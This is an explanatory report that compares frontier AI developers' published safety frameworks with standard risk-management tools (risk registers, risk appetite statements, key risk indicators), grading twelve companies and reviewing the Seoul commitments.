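# Public evidence on risk registers, risk appetite statements and risk indicators at frontier AI developers

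## The three tools and what would count as evidence of them

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the practice of identifying, rating, owning, treating and reporting all of an organisation's significant risks in one system. Companies in banking, energy and aviation commonly do this with a risk register, a risk appetite statement and key risk indicators. The register is a continuously updated list of identified risks, with an owner, rating, controls and actions for each. The appetite statement, which the board of directors normally approves, sets out how much risk of each kind the organisation will accept. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measure that the organisation tracks over time as a proxy for a risk's level, with a preset value that triggers action.

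The three tools depend on each other. A developer can rank risks in a register, but without an appetite statement it has no set point at which to stop. It also can't enforce a limit unless it uses indicators to measure risk against that limit.

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are the best-known early policies for managing severe risks from such models. These policies are generally called safety frameworks. Thirteen more companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI, agreed to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve developers with a published framework. A framework typically covers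 how the developer looks for risks, which capability thresholds it watches (levels of model ability at which it promises stronger safeguards), what those safeguards are, when it would pause, and who decides. Developers also publish system cards, which accompany a model's release and describe its tests, risk findings and safeguards. Most of the rest of the public record consists of transparency reports, legal and investor disclosures, and accounts of incidents.

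### Where the definitions come from

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is one of two bodies that supply most of the vocabulary. Its guideline *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. An organisation that follows the guideline identifies its risks, analyses them, compares the results with criteria set beforehand, treats the risks that do not meet them, and keeps monitoring. ISO marked the guideline for revision in October 2024.

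ISO keeps its definitions in a separate vocabulary. From 2009 that was Guide 73; in 2022 ISO 31073 replaced it and took over many of its definitions with little or no change. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reprints the new text in full. There a risk owner is the "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk", and residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment, which can include risk that nobody has identified. (Inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, has no entry.)

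Neither "risk register" nor "key risk indicator" has an entry either, and ISO 31000 never uses the word "register". It does call for nearly everything that a register holds. Management should name the risk owners, document the remaining risk and keep it under review, and write treatment plans that give the proposed actions, the people accountable, the resources, the performance measures and the dates. A company could therefore follow ISO 31000 in full without using the word, so the absence of "risk register" from a developer's documents is only weak evidence that the developer doesn't have one.

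The other body is COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private group sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) emphasises strategy. It defines ERM as the culture, capabilities and practices by which an organisation manages risk while setting and carrying out its strategy. Of its twenty principles, the most relevant here are that the board oversees risk and that the organisation defines its risk appetite, rates and prioritises risks, and considers them together as a portfolio. COSO also lists common misunderstandings of its earlier framework, including the idea that ERM amounts to an inventory of risks.

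The fullest account of indicators is a paper that COSO commissioned, *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010). It describes key risk indicators (KRIs) as metrics that give an early signal of rising exposure, whereas performance indicators mostly record what has already happened. For example, write-offs of unpaid customer bills are a performance indicator, while the financial results of the company's 25 largest customers are a KRI, because trouble there comes before the unpaid bills. In another example, the managers of a buffet restaurant chain watch petrol prices. Higher prices leave families in the chain's market with less to spend on eating out, so watching them gives the managers time to switch their advertising to cheaper meals before customer numbers fall. Management sets the trigger levels in advance, together with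 the action that follows each.

### Appetite and tolerance

On these two words the sources part ways, and the difference affects how to read AI developers' documents.

In the ISO vocabulary, appetite is the "amount and type of risk that an organization is willing to pursue or retain". Tolerance is the organisation's readiness to bear the residual risk to reach its objectives. ISO 31000 uses neither word, but it recommends that the organisation specify the amount and type of risk that it may or may not take, which is effectively its appetite.

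COSO defines risk appetite much as ISO does. A set of compliance training slides, *Risk Appetite Tolerance*, quotes COSO's definition as the types and amount of risk, on a broad level, that an organisation will accept in pursuit of value. COSO defines tolerance differently from ISO, as the boundaries of acceptable variation in performance. If an airline aims for 85% of flights on time and accepts anything above 80%, that five-point margin is a tolerance in COSO's sense. In ISO's sense, the airline's tolerance would be its readiness to keep flying with whatever risk of engine failure remains after maintenance. According to COSO, staying within tolerance gives management more assurance that the organisation is staying within its appetite. Practitioners regularly mix up the terms, and Internal Auditor's *Risk Consumption* (2018) described the confusion as something for auditors to clear up.

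Work on AI uses "risk tolerance" in another way. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the organisation SaferAI, adapts practice from aviation, nuclear power and other industries to AI developers. The paper defines a risk tolerance as a well-characterised level of risk that a developer must not exceed. Under the framework, developers should preferably express it as a probability times a severity over a period. Where severity is hard to quantify, they may instead give a numerical probability for a described scenario, such as a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The framework follows the example of American aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours, or about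 114,000 years of continuous flying.

This is a ceiling on risk, so it is closer to ISO's and COSO's appetite than to COSO's tolerance. From here on, "risk tolerance" means the maximum acceptable level of a particular risk, and "risk appetite statement" means the organisation-wide document. Sources also differ on the board's role in risk appetite. COSO has the board review, challenge and concur with the appetite that management proposes. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, quoted in the textbook chapter *Risk Appetite*, goes further for operational risk at banks and advises boards to approve the statement themselves.

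### A register row for an AI developer

Campos and colleagues propose that AI developers keep a register and suggest what each entry could record. Their template also uses key control indicators (KCIs), which measure how well a safeguard works and have a minimum that it must meet. The template's main purpose is to link the two kinds of indicator. When a KRI reaches a given level, a given KCI must have reached its minimum, or the developer holds back.

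The template has no field for the limit, so the row below adds one. Without it, nobody could say whether the residual risk is acceptable. The risk is AI-assisted development of biological weapons. Every entry in the right-hand column is invented.

| Field | What it records | Invented entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk owner | The individual responsible for managing the risk | Head of biosecurity |
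| Appetite limit (not in the template) | The most risk that the board accepts | A 0.1% chance per year that the company's models give decisive help to a biological attack with more than 1,000 deaths |
| Inherent risk level | The risk from the company's riskiest model before safeguards | 0.6% per year |
| Residual risk level | The risk from the same model after safeguards | About 0.08% per year |
| KRI | A proxy measure for the risk, tracked over time | Score on a confidential test of laboratory problem-solving, run on each new model and every three months. Last readings: 31%, 38%, 46% |
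| Safeguard status and KCI | The safeguards and how well they work | Filters and account checks stop 86% of the misuse campaigns that outside testers simulate |
| KRI-to-KCI mapping | The KRI level at which a KCI must reach its minimum, with the residual risk to expect | At a test score of 50%, safeguards must stop at least 90% of campaigns. Expected residual risk: 0.1% per year |
| Action plan | Steps, dates, responsibilities and resources | Improved filter in service by 1 March, with four engineers. If the score reaches 50% while the stop rate is below 90%, the owner holds the release and tells the board's risk committee within two days |

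In the row, the residual risk is *I* × (1 − *s*), where *I* is the inherent risk and *s* is the share of campaigns that safeguards stop. Today that is 0.6% × 0.14, or about 0.08%, which is within the 0.1% limit. In the company's risk model, the inherent risk is 1% per year once a model scores 50% on the test. Safeguards would then have to stop at least 1 − 0.1/1 = 90% of campaigns to keep the residual risk within the limit.

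Suppose the next model does score 50% and the new filter is late. The stop rate is still 86%, so the expected residual risk is 1% × 0.14 = 0.14% per year, which is over the limit. The committee hears about the breach within two days, and the owner holds the release until the stop rate reaches 90% or the board openly changes the limit. Campos and colleagues call this a three-way relationship, because any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third. In their own hacking example, which is also fictional, a score of 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, would require a specified level of security against theft of the model to keep the risk of some $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year.

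The 1% is the weak point because nobody has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to calculate it, so it would rest on expert judgement about each step of a scenario. The formula also assumes that someone the safeguards stop once does not come back with a better plan. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that a given KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. A developer might reasonably answer that false precision is worse than none and fill in the row with "high", "medium" and "low". It would still be a register row, since ISO allows qualitative ratings, and an owner with a dated action plan is useful however the risk is rated.

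### Cases that look like the tools

A good deal of what AI developers publish resembles one of the tools without clearly being one.

A fair test of a risk register is whether its entries would change when the risks do. A developer's policy might name biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems as its areas of concern, with a page on each. That is only a list of risk categories. It has no owners, current ratings or actions with dates, and a reader could not tell from it whether any of the risks had gone up since last quarter. Adding the safeguards for each area and naming a responsible committee would bring the policy closer to a register, but if the text stays the same from January to December, it cannot be a record of where each risk stands.

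Evidence of risk appetite is harder to identify. The statement "We will not release a model that could help someone kill thousands of people" describes an intolerable harm but does not specify how much risk of it the developer will accept. Almost any capable model could give such help with some very small probability, so a developer that accepted no probability at all could release nothing. A number would specify the amount but is not strictly necessary, since ISO and COSO both refer to an amount of risk without requiring a figure. A statement that the chance must be "remote" would count as a loose risk appetite if the developer explained what it means by "remote" and showed how the word affects release decisions.

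Risk indicators are most often confused with test results. A system card that reports a model's 46% score on a biology test gives only one reading. Beasley and colleagues want indicators that can be compared over time, with trigger points and action plans set before the reading comes in. A developer falls short if it runs the same test on every model and publishes every score but never commits to a value at which it would act. It also falls short if it commits to a threshold but uses a different test each time, because nobody can then see the risk approaching. Campos and colleagues count capability thresholds as key risk indicator thresholds, and as the most important ones for an AI developer. A developer that publishes capability thresholds can therefore reasonably claim to have trigger points, but the thresholds don't show whether it tracks the risk over time.

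Beasley and colleagues think a single key risk indicator (KRI) is unlikely to capture every aspect of a developing risk, and they warn that a badly designed one can create a false sense of security.

### Four evidence grades

The findings in later sections carry one of four grades, according to what the public record contains for a given developer and tool.

| Grade | Risk register | Risk appetite statement | Key risk indicator |
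| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool named | The developer states that it keeps a risk register | The developer states that it has a risk appetite or risk tolerance statement | The developer states that it uses key risk indicators |
| Working equivalent described | Under another name, a record that the developer keeps up to date, with an owner, rating, controls and actions for each risk | Under another name, a limit for each kind of risk that joins severity to likelihood, with approval at the top of the company | Under another name, a repeated measure with a preset trigger value and an action that follows |
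| Partial elements only | For example, risk categories with safeguards but no owners or ratings | For example, an intolerable harm with no likelihood attached | For example, test scores without a trigger value, or a trigger value without repeated measurement |
| Nothing published | No public text that bears on the tool | No public text that bears on the tool | No public text that bears on the tool |

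The order of the grades does not rank quality. A company can receive "tool named" for one sentence in a filing, while a company that never uses the term may describe something that works better. The grades also measure only what companies publish. Stelling and colleagues caution that the documented commitments in their own assessment may not reflect actual practice, and this limitation applies to every grade above.

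When a developer says "We maintain a risk register", it is making a claim about itself, while an assessor who reads that developer's framework and awards no marks for risk ownership is making an inference from a document. Nobody outside the company can know, without access to its records, whether the head of biosecurity opened the register last month or whether anyone would hold a release because of it.

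### Why silence is weak evidence

Registers are normally internal documents. Campos and colleagues describe theirs as an internal tool meant to give all of a company's employees current information on each risk. ISO asks organisations to consider how sensitive the information is when they decide how to handle risk records. A careful company would not publish a row like the invented one above, because it would help an attacker to know the share of misuse campaigns that get past the safeguards and the date by which the company hopes to fix the problem.

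An outsider learns little when a developer publishes no register. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all developers keep a register and that one in twenty of those would publish it. If a developer publishes none, the chance that it keeps one falls from 50% to about 49%.

There is more reason to expect appetite statements to be public, because ISO says top management should decide how much risk the organisation may take and communicate this to stakeholders as well as staff. If half of the developers that have such a statement would publish it, finding none lowers the chance that a developer has one from 50% to about 33%. That is still far from proof, but it is no longer negligible. For indicators, a lack of published trigger values is stronger evidence that none exist when a developer publishes many test scores than when it publishes no scores, since it has already accepted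 the drawbacks of disclosure.

The starting guess of 50% is probably too high, at least for indicators called KRIs. According to the NC State ERM Initiative's *The Art & Science of Key Risk Indicators*, most ERM programmes begin at a very basic level and typically add KRIs only as they mature. Most frontier AI developers are young companies.

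## What companies promised at Seoul and what they published

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed within months. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the British government's text, contains eight numbered commitments. The commitments are voluntary, and the text sets no penalty for breaking them.

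### The eight commitments and the three tools

The right-hand column gives the part of a register, appetite statement or indicator that each commitment most resembles.

| Commitment | What the company promises | Nearest part of the three tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | To assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, taking account of how well safeguards work | Ratings in a risk register |
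| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, check for breaches and monitor how close a model is to one | The limit in an appetite statement; the measure behind a key risk indicator (KRI) |
| III | To explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds | Controls in a risk register |
| IV | To set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and to hold back if it cannot keep the risk below | The action that follows a KRI trigger |
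| V | To keep improving its methods, and to monitor whether its safeguards are adequate | Key control indicators (KCIs) |
| VI | To review its internal governance and assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Owners in a risk register |
| VII | To be open about how it carries out I–VI, with exceptions for security and commercial secrets | None, but it affects what outsiders can see |
| VIII | To explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its compliance | None |

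None of the tools appears by name in the text. It does not contain the words "register", "appetite", "tolerance", "indicator", "board" or "probability".

Commitment II comes closest to standard risk management. Companies must explain how they decided on their thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. They may define the thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors, as long as one can tell whether a model has breached them. A company could therefore comply by using capability thresholds, without deciding how large a chance of harm it would accept. If it instead used estimates of risk and attached a probability and a severity to each, it would have most of what belongs in a risk appetite statement.

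### What a signatory could leave out

A signatory can comply without keeping a risk register. It has to assess risks, choose safeguards and assign responsibilities, but it does not have to keep the results in a single record or update them between models. It can assign responsibilities to a committee instead of naming an owner for each risk. The commitments cover only severe risks from frontier models, not the company's other risks, such as a large lawsuit or the loss of a major supplier.

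The Seoul commitments lack two elements of a risk appetite statement: the amount of risk a company will accept and approval by its board. They do not require directors to see the thresholds, let alone agree to them.

It is less clear whether the Seoul commitments require key risk indicators (KRIs). A company needs some kind of scale to know how close a model is to a breach, so a signatory that took the monitoring seriously would probably end up with something like a KRI. But the commitments set no interval for the monitoring and do not require the same measure each time, so a company could keep its promise with results that nobody can compare.

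Commitment VII lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The company should still share the details with trusted actors, including its home government. A signatory could therefore keep an excellent risk register, show it to officials and publish none of it. Some governments may know more about these systems than the public does.

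### The promise to stop

Commitment IV has the firmest wording in the text. Companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below the thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. They still have considerable room for judgement, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether the remaining risk is below them.

A company could try to use that room to add a marginal-risk clause, which judges its model by what competitors' models already make possible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, says a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others continue with weaker safeguards, but a moving baseline may let risk rise gradually. The case for the clause is reasonable when a rival's model already provides the same dangerous help,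 because holding back would prevent little. The clause is harder to reconcile with the Seoul text when each new model adds some danger, because several small additions can together exceed a level that every company once called intolerable.

Companies are also expected to change their approach as the science develops. The Seoul commitments allow this if companies announce the changes publicly and give their reasons. A developer could therefore weaken its framework, explain why, and still comply with the letter of the commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened commitments without a clear justification, which is harder to defend.

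### Who signed and who published

The original sixteen companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later. The update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) reported the same day that they included Chinese companies. The Paris summit, which was the deadline, opened three days later.

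METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and helped to originate the idea of safety frameworks, keeps the most useful record of what followed. An early version of its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had eleven publishers and did not include NVIDIA. By March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, whose document was still a draft.

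That leaves eight of the twenty signatories. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices and Samsung had published a safety framework for on-device AI, but METR does not count either as a framework for severe risks. The other six had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Stelling and colleagues name the same six. The Frontier Model Forum puts the number of publishers slightly higher, at "more than a dozen", possibly because it also counts documents like those from IBM and Samsung.

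The total was still twelve in METR's December 2025 edition. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has experts grade nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its evidence, collected up to 3 June 2026, shows that Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) had still not published a framework. The index does not cover the other four missing companies, so their position in late 2026 is unconfirmed. If none of the twelve has withdrawn its framework, between twelve and sixteen companies had published one by June 2026, not counting IBM and Samsung.

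A promise to set thresholds doesn't count as a threshold, so on the Seoul record alone, the six companies without a published framework get the grade "nothing published" for all three tools. Mistral may have a framework it hasn't published, because it has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies supply one to the EU AI Office.

Signing also made less difference than one might expect. DeepSeek and Alibaba neither signed nor published a framework, but Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also did not sign, has one. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory's assessment of frontier risks under that framework.

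### What the published frameworks share

Stelling and colleagues list the UK AI Safety Institute, the Frontier Model Forum and METR as organisations that have described the frameworks without scoring them. METR's review is the easiest to use for comparison because METR counts features. In August 2024, METR identified nine elements shared by the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies, and it later looked for them in the other nine policies. The counts below are from the March and December 2025 editions of its review.

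| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Policies without it in December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | 11 | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
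| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | None |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 | 12 | None |

METR's list includes neither a current record of risks with owners and ratings nor a limit expressed as a probability. This is weak evidence that the frameworks lack them, because METR was looking for features that three early policies shared and would have left out a register that appeared in only one company's framework.

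The counts are more informative about indicators. Eight policies have capability thresholds, some schedule for testing and a condition for halting development or deployment, which together make at least the outline of an indicator. They are the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so the counts don't show whether a company repeats the same measure or sets its trigger at a sensible level.

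They also allow a check on commitment IV. If a company promises not to develop or deploy a model when the risk is too high, its framework ought to contain conditions for halting both. In METR's December edition, only six frameworks contained such conditions: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that four of these six (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. The institute does not grade G42 or Microsoft.

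The Frontier Model Forum says frameworks typically combine capability thresholds with another threshold for deciding whether a model, with safeguards in place, is safe enough to release or train further. This other threshold is closer to risk appetite because it concerns residual risk. But the Forum says that risk estimates in this field are mostly qualitative, and that any numbers often come from expert judgement rather than historical data. METR noted in its March edition that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

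### From a published policy to a working system

A published framework is evidence that a company wrote a policy, but not that the company follows it. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to share evaluation results, yet according to Stelling and colleagues it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, where such results normally appear. The draft framework also contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests. The final version, published that August, omitted those thresholds. METR still counts xAI's policy among the nine with capability thresholds, quoting a passage about quantitative thresholds that the company "may utilize".

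METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them since February 2026. These revisions change the policy's rules. They don't show whether Anthropic keeps a risk register, which would record where each risk stands under those rules.

The Future of Life Institute rates the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, meaning that most of the individual policies, processes and safeguards in them are operating. It rates those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's rating is self-reported, since the institute cites the company's own survey answer as the source.

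Developers may also do more risk management than their frameworks describe. The Frontier Model Forum says many developers have comprehensive AI risk management policies covering a broad range of risks, and that safety frameworks add additional scrutiny for the most severe ones. The Forum represents these companies, so its account is not independent, but it is plausible, particularly for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which were large listed companies long before they wrote safety frameworks. If they keep risk registers, those registers may well be part of a company-wide risk system, and a safety framework would have little reason to mention them.

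## Safety frameworks: is there a risk register?

None of the twelve published safety frameworks sets out a complete risk register, under that name or any other. Anthropic's comes closest. Most of the others list severe risks and safeguards, but not who is responsible for a given risk or how high it currently is.

Several frameworks changed during 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI has two documents in force. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the risks it considers most serious, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how it meets Californian and European rules. When OpenAI (2026) released the newer document, it described the older one as still the foundation of its approach. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on 18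 August that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company still used the Preparedness Framework two weeks later to classify its Astra model. Google DeepMind (2025) added a new type of capability level to its framework in April 2026. For the other nine companies, the table reflects the wording in force in December 2025, mostly as METR summarised it.

| Company | Register fields present | Main fields missing | Grade |
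| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Risks, safeguards and their effectiveness, remaining risk, plans; a new report every three to six months | An owner for each risk | Partial elements only (close to a working equivalent) |
| OpenAI | Risks, safeguards, residual risk for each deployment that needs a safeguards report | An owner for each risk; one record across all models | Partial elements only |
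| Google DeepMind | Five risk areas with capability levels and safeguards | Owners, current ratings, dated actions | Partial elements only |
| Meta | Numbered outcomes and threat scenarios; three risk levels | Owners, current ratings, dated actions | Partial elements only |
| Microsoft | Three risk areas, each with four risk levels; executives who decide on deployment | An owner for each risk, current ratings, dated actions | Partial elements only |
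| Amazon | Three risk areas with thresholds and safeguards | Owners, current ratings, dated actions | Partial elements only |
| NVIDIA | A repository of hazards; scores for likelihood, severity and observability | The repository's entries, owners, dated actions | Partial elements only |
| xAI | Two risk areas with safeguards; a plan to appoint risk owners | The owners' names, current ratings, dated actions | Partial elements only |
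| Cohere | Harms with ratings for likelihood and severity; safeguards | An owner for each risk, dated actions | Partial elements only |
| G42 | Two risk areas with safeguards | An owner for each risk, current ratings, dated actions | Partial elements only |
| Magic | Four threat models with illustrative capability levels | Owners, current ratings, dated actions | Partial elements only |
| Naver | Two risk areas with safeguards | Owners, current ratings, dated actions | Partial elements only |

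All twelve frameworks get the same grade, but they differ widely. G42's has an initial list of two dangerous capabilities to monitor, while Anthropic's promises regular public reports on how much risk remains.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Each report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models on a given date, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. The company must describe its threat models (the specific ways a model could cause catastrophe), the evidence about what its models can do, and its safeguards and how effective they are. For each threat model, it analyses the "remaining absolute risk", meaning the residual risk. It also sets out how it plans to keep monitoring and reducing the risks.

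That covers most of what a row in a risk register contains. The reports also meet the test that entries change when the risks do, because Anthropic has to explain how its safeguards have changed since the previous report, including temporary lapses. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. It has 30 days to do the same for an internal model after recognising that the model poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

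Anthropic keeps a separate public list of actions, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) recorded two goals as achieved and replaced one of them, launching some ambitious research projects, with more detailed goals for the projects. An action list in a working risk register would change in much the same way. The goals are not binding, but the company promises to grade itself on them openly and to try not to lower them simply because it can't meet them.

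A report every three to six months is slow for a record that is supposed to be continuously updated. Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy required evaluations every three months, and the company completed one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one pushed teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. That argument is reasonable for difficult laboratory evaluations but applies less well to the rest of a register. Someone can check every month whether a filter still works or an action is overdue without repeating the evaluations.

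The main gap is that Anthropic's policy does not name a separate owner for each risk, such as biological weapons or misalignment. Internal experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. If the officer counts as the owner of every risk, Anthropic has a working equivalent of a register. The grade in the table is lower because a register should have an owner for each risk, and implementing the whole policy is not quite the same as owning each risk in it.

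### OpenAI's reports on each deployment

The Preparedness Framework has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI maintains a threat model for each category, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, reviews and approves it. A table lists the capability thresholds, the harm associated with each, and guidelines for the safeguards.

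The more register-like material is in the reports that staff prepare for the group. Every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests before deployment, and the results go into a Capabilities Report. If the model has reached a threshold, a Safeguards Report should list the ways the harm could happen, match each one to safeguards, describe how well the safeguards work and assess the residual risk. These contents correspond to the risk description, controls and rating in a row of a risk register.

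However, OpenAI prepares these reports for deployments, whereas a register has one entry for each risk. If three deployed models could each help a novice make a biological weapon, OpenAI might judge the residual risk acceptable in three separate reports without having to state the total. Anthropic's Risk Reports avoid this problem because they cover all deployed models together.

The reports can also become outdated. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the published risk report for its most capable models under EU rules. It does not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, even though attackers may have found better ways to use the same model. The company partly addresses this gap by promising an update if it has reason to think the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example after a serious incident.

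In one respect, OpenAI's first framework was closer to a risk register than the current one. The 2023 version rated each risk category before safeguards (inherent risk) and after them (residual risk), using the same scale of low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or below. The 2025 version dropped "low" and "medium" because, according to the company, they played no operational part in its work. A register would keep them, because someone should monitor a risk that moves from low to medium.

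### NVIDIA, Cohere and Meta

NVIDIA's framework uses the vocabulary closest to that of a risk register. The company refers to a "comprehensive repository of potential hazards", which it maps to assets, and it scores risks by likelihood, severity and observability (how readily somebody would notice the problem). Engineers use almost the same three factors in failure mode and effects analysis, a long-established method of ranking the ways a product can fail.

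The mapping to assets suggests that NVIDIA's repository of hazards is more than a general reference list for engineers to consult when they design a product. If every asset has its own scored hazards, the company has the beginnings of a risk register. The hazards would still need owners and actions, and outsiders can't tell whether they have either because NVIDIA has not published the entries.

Cohere, which sells language models mainly to businesses, rates harms by likelihood and severity, as a conventional risk register would. Its list includes more everyday harms than those of other developers, which concentrate on mass-casualty weapons. METR gives malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code as examples. A company can encounter these harms often enough to check its likelihood ratings against experience. But for the list to work as a register, Cohere would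 need to revise its ratings as incidents come in and record what it is doing about each harm.

NVIDIA and Cohere are also two of the three companies without capability thresholds in METR's count. Developers that rate risks in the conventional way therefore tend to lack capability thresholds, which the other frameworks rely on most, and few companies appear to use both.

Meta's framework has the most orderly list. It starts with catastrophic outcomes and breaks each into numbered threat scenarios. The chemical and biological area has three outcomes and five scenarios in total. Outcome 1 is the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skills. In one of its two scenarios, small groups of such people can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. Meta rates a model as a moderate, high or critical risk by how much it would help someone carry out a scenario.

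The numbering would let Meta follow a single scenario from one model to the next. If the company records its assessments under these numbers, with a person responsible for each scenario, it already has a good register. The published table lists only the scenarios. It covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, but not loss of control over AI systems.

### Who owns the listed risks

ISO's definition of a risk owner requires both accountability and authority, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer arguably has both. The officer is responsible for implementing the policy, approves decisions on training and deployment, checks that major contracts are consistent with the policy and oversees the allocation of resources. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces the post to the first version of the policy. In October 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* announced that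 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, would succeed Sam McCandlish in the post. Stelling and colleagues found no other framework that described a comparable executive role in detail.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group assesses residual risk and makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to accept the risk. The group can't block a decision by withholding its advice. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. This makes it clear who has final authority over a release, but it is much less clear who should notice that biological risk has gone up when no release is being considered.

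The Frontier Governance Framework does little to fill the gap. In the section on responsibility, OpenAI assigns compliance to two legal entities, one for California and one for the European Union, and gives oversight in the EU to the board of its Irish company. The document lists a Head of Preparedness, a Head of Safety Systems and a Chief Information Security Officer as people who may propose changes to the framework. One of them may well own the cybersecurity risk in practice, but OpenAI has not said so publicly.

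At Microsoft, the executives responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, review the assessment and decide whether to deploy a model. They have the authority of a risk owner at release. The framework does not divide the risks among them, so it is unclear whether any one of them is accountable for a particular risk, such as offensive cyber operations, after release.

xAI is the company that uses ISO's term. In its framework of August 2025 it stated that it intended to designate risk owners, with separate owners for areas such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This division is closer to a register than Anthropic's single officer, since each area would have somebody who could not point to a colleague. But xAI only expressed an intention, and it named nobody. Anthropic has filled a broad post, while xAI has described several narrower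 ones that may or may not exist.

### How a risk enters or leaves the list

A working register needs a rule for adding and closing entries, or it fills up with old worries and misses new ones. OpenAI has the clearest published rule. It tracks a capability only if the associated risk meets five criteria:

- It is plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
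- It is measurable with tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
- It is severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- It is new, in that nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021.
- Its harm is immediate, or becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

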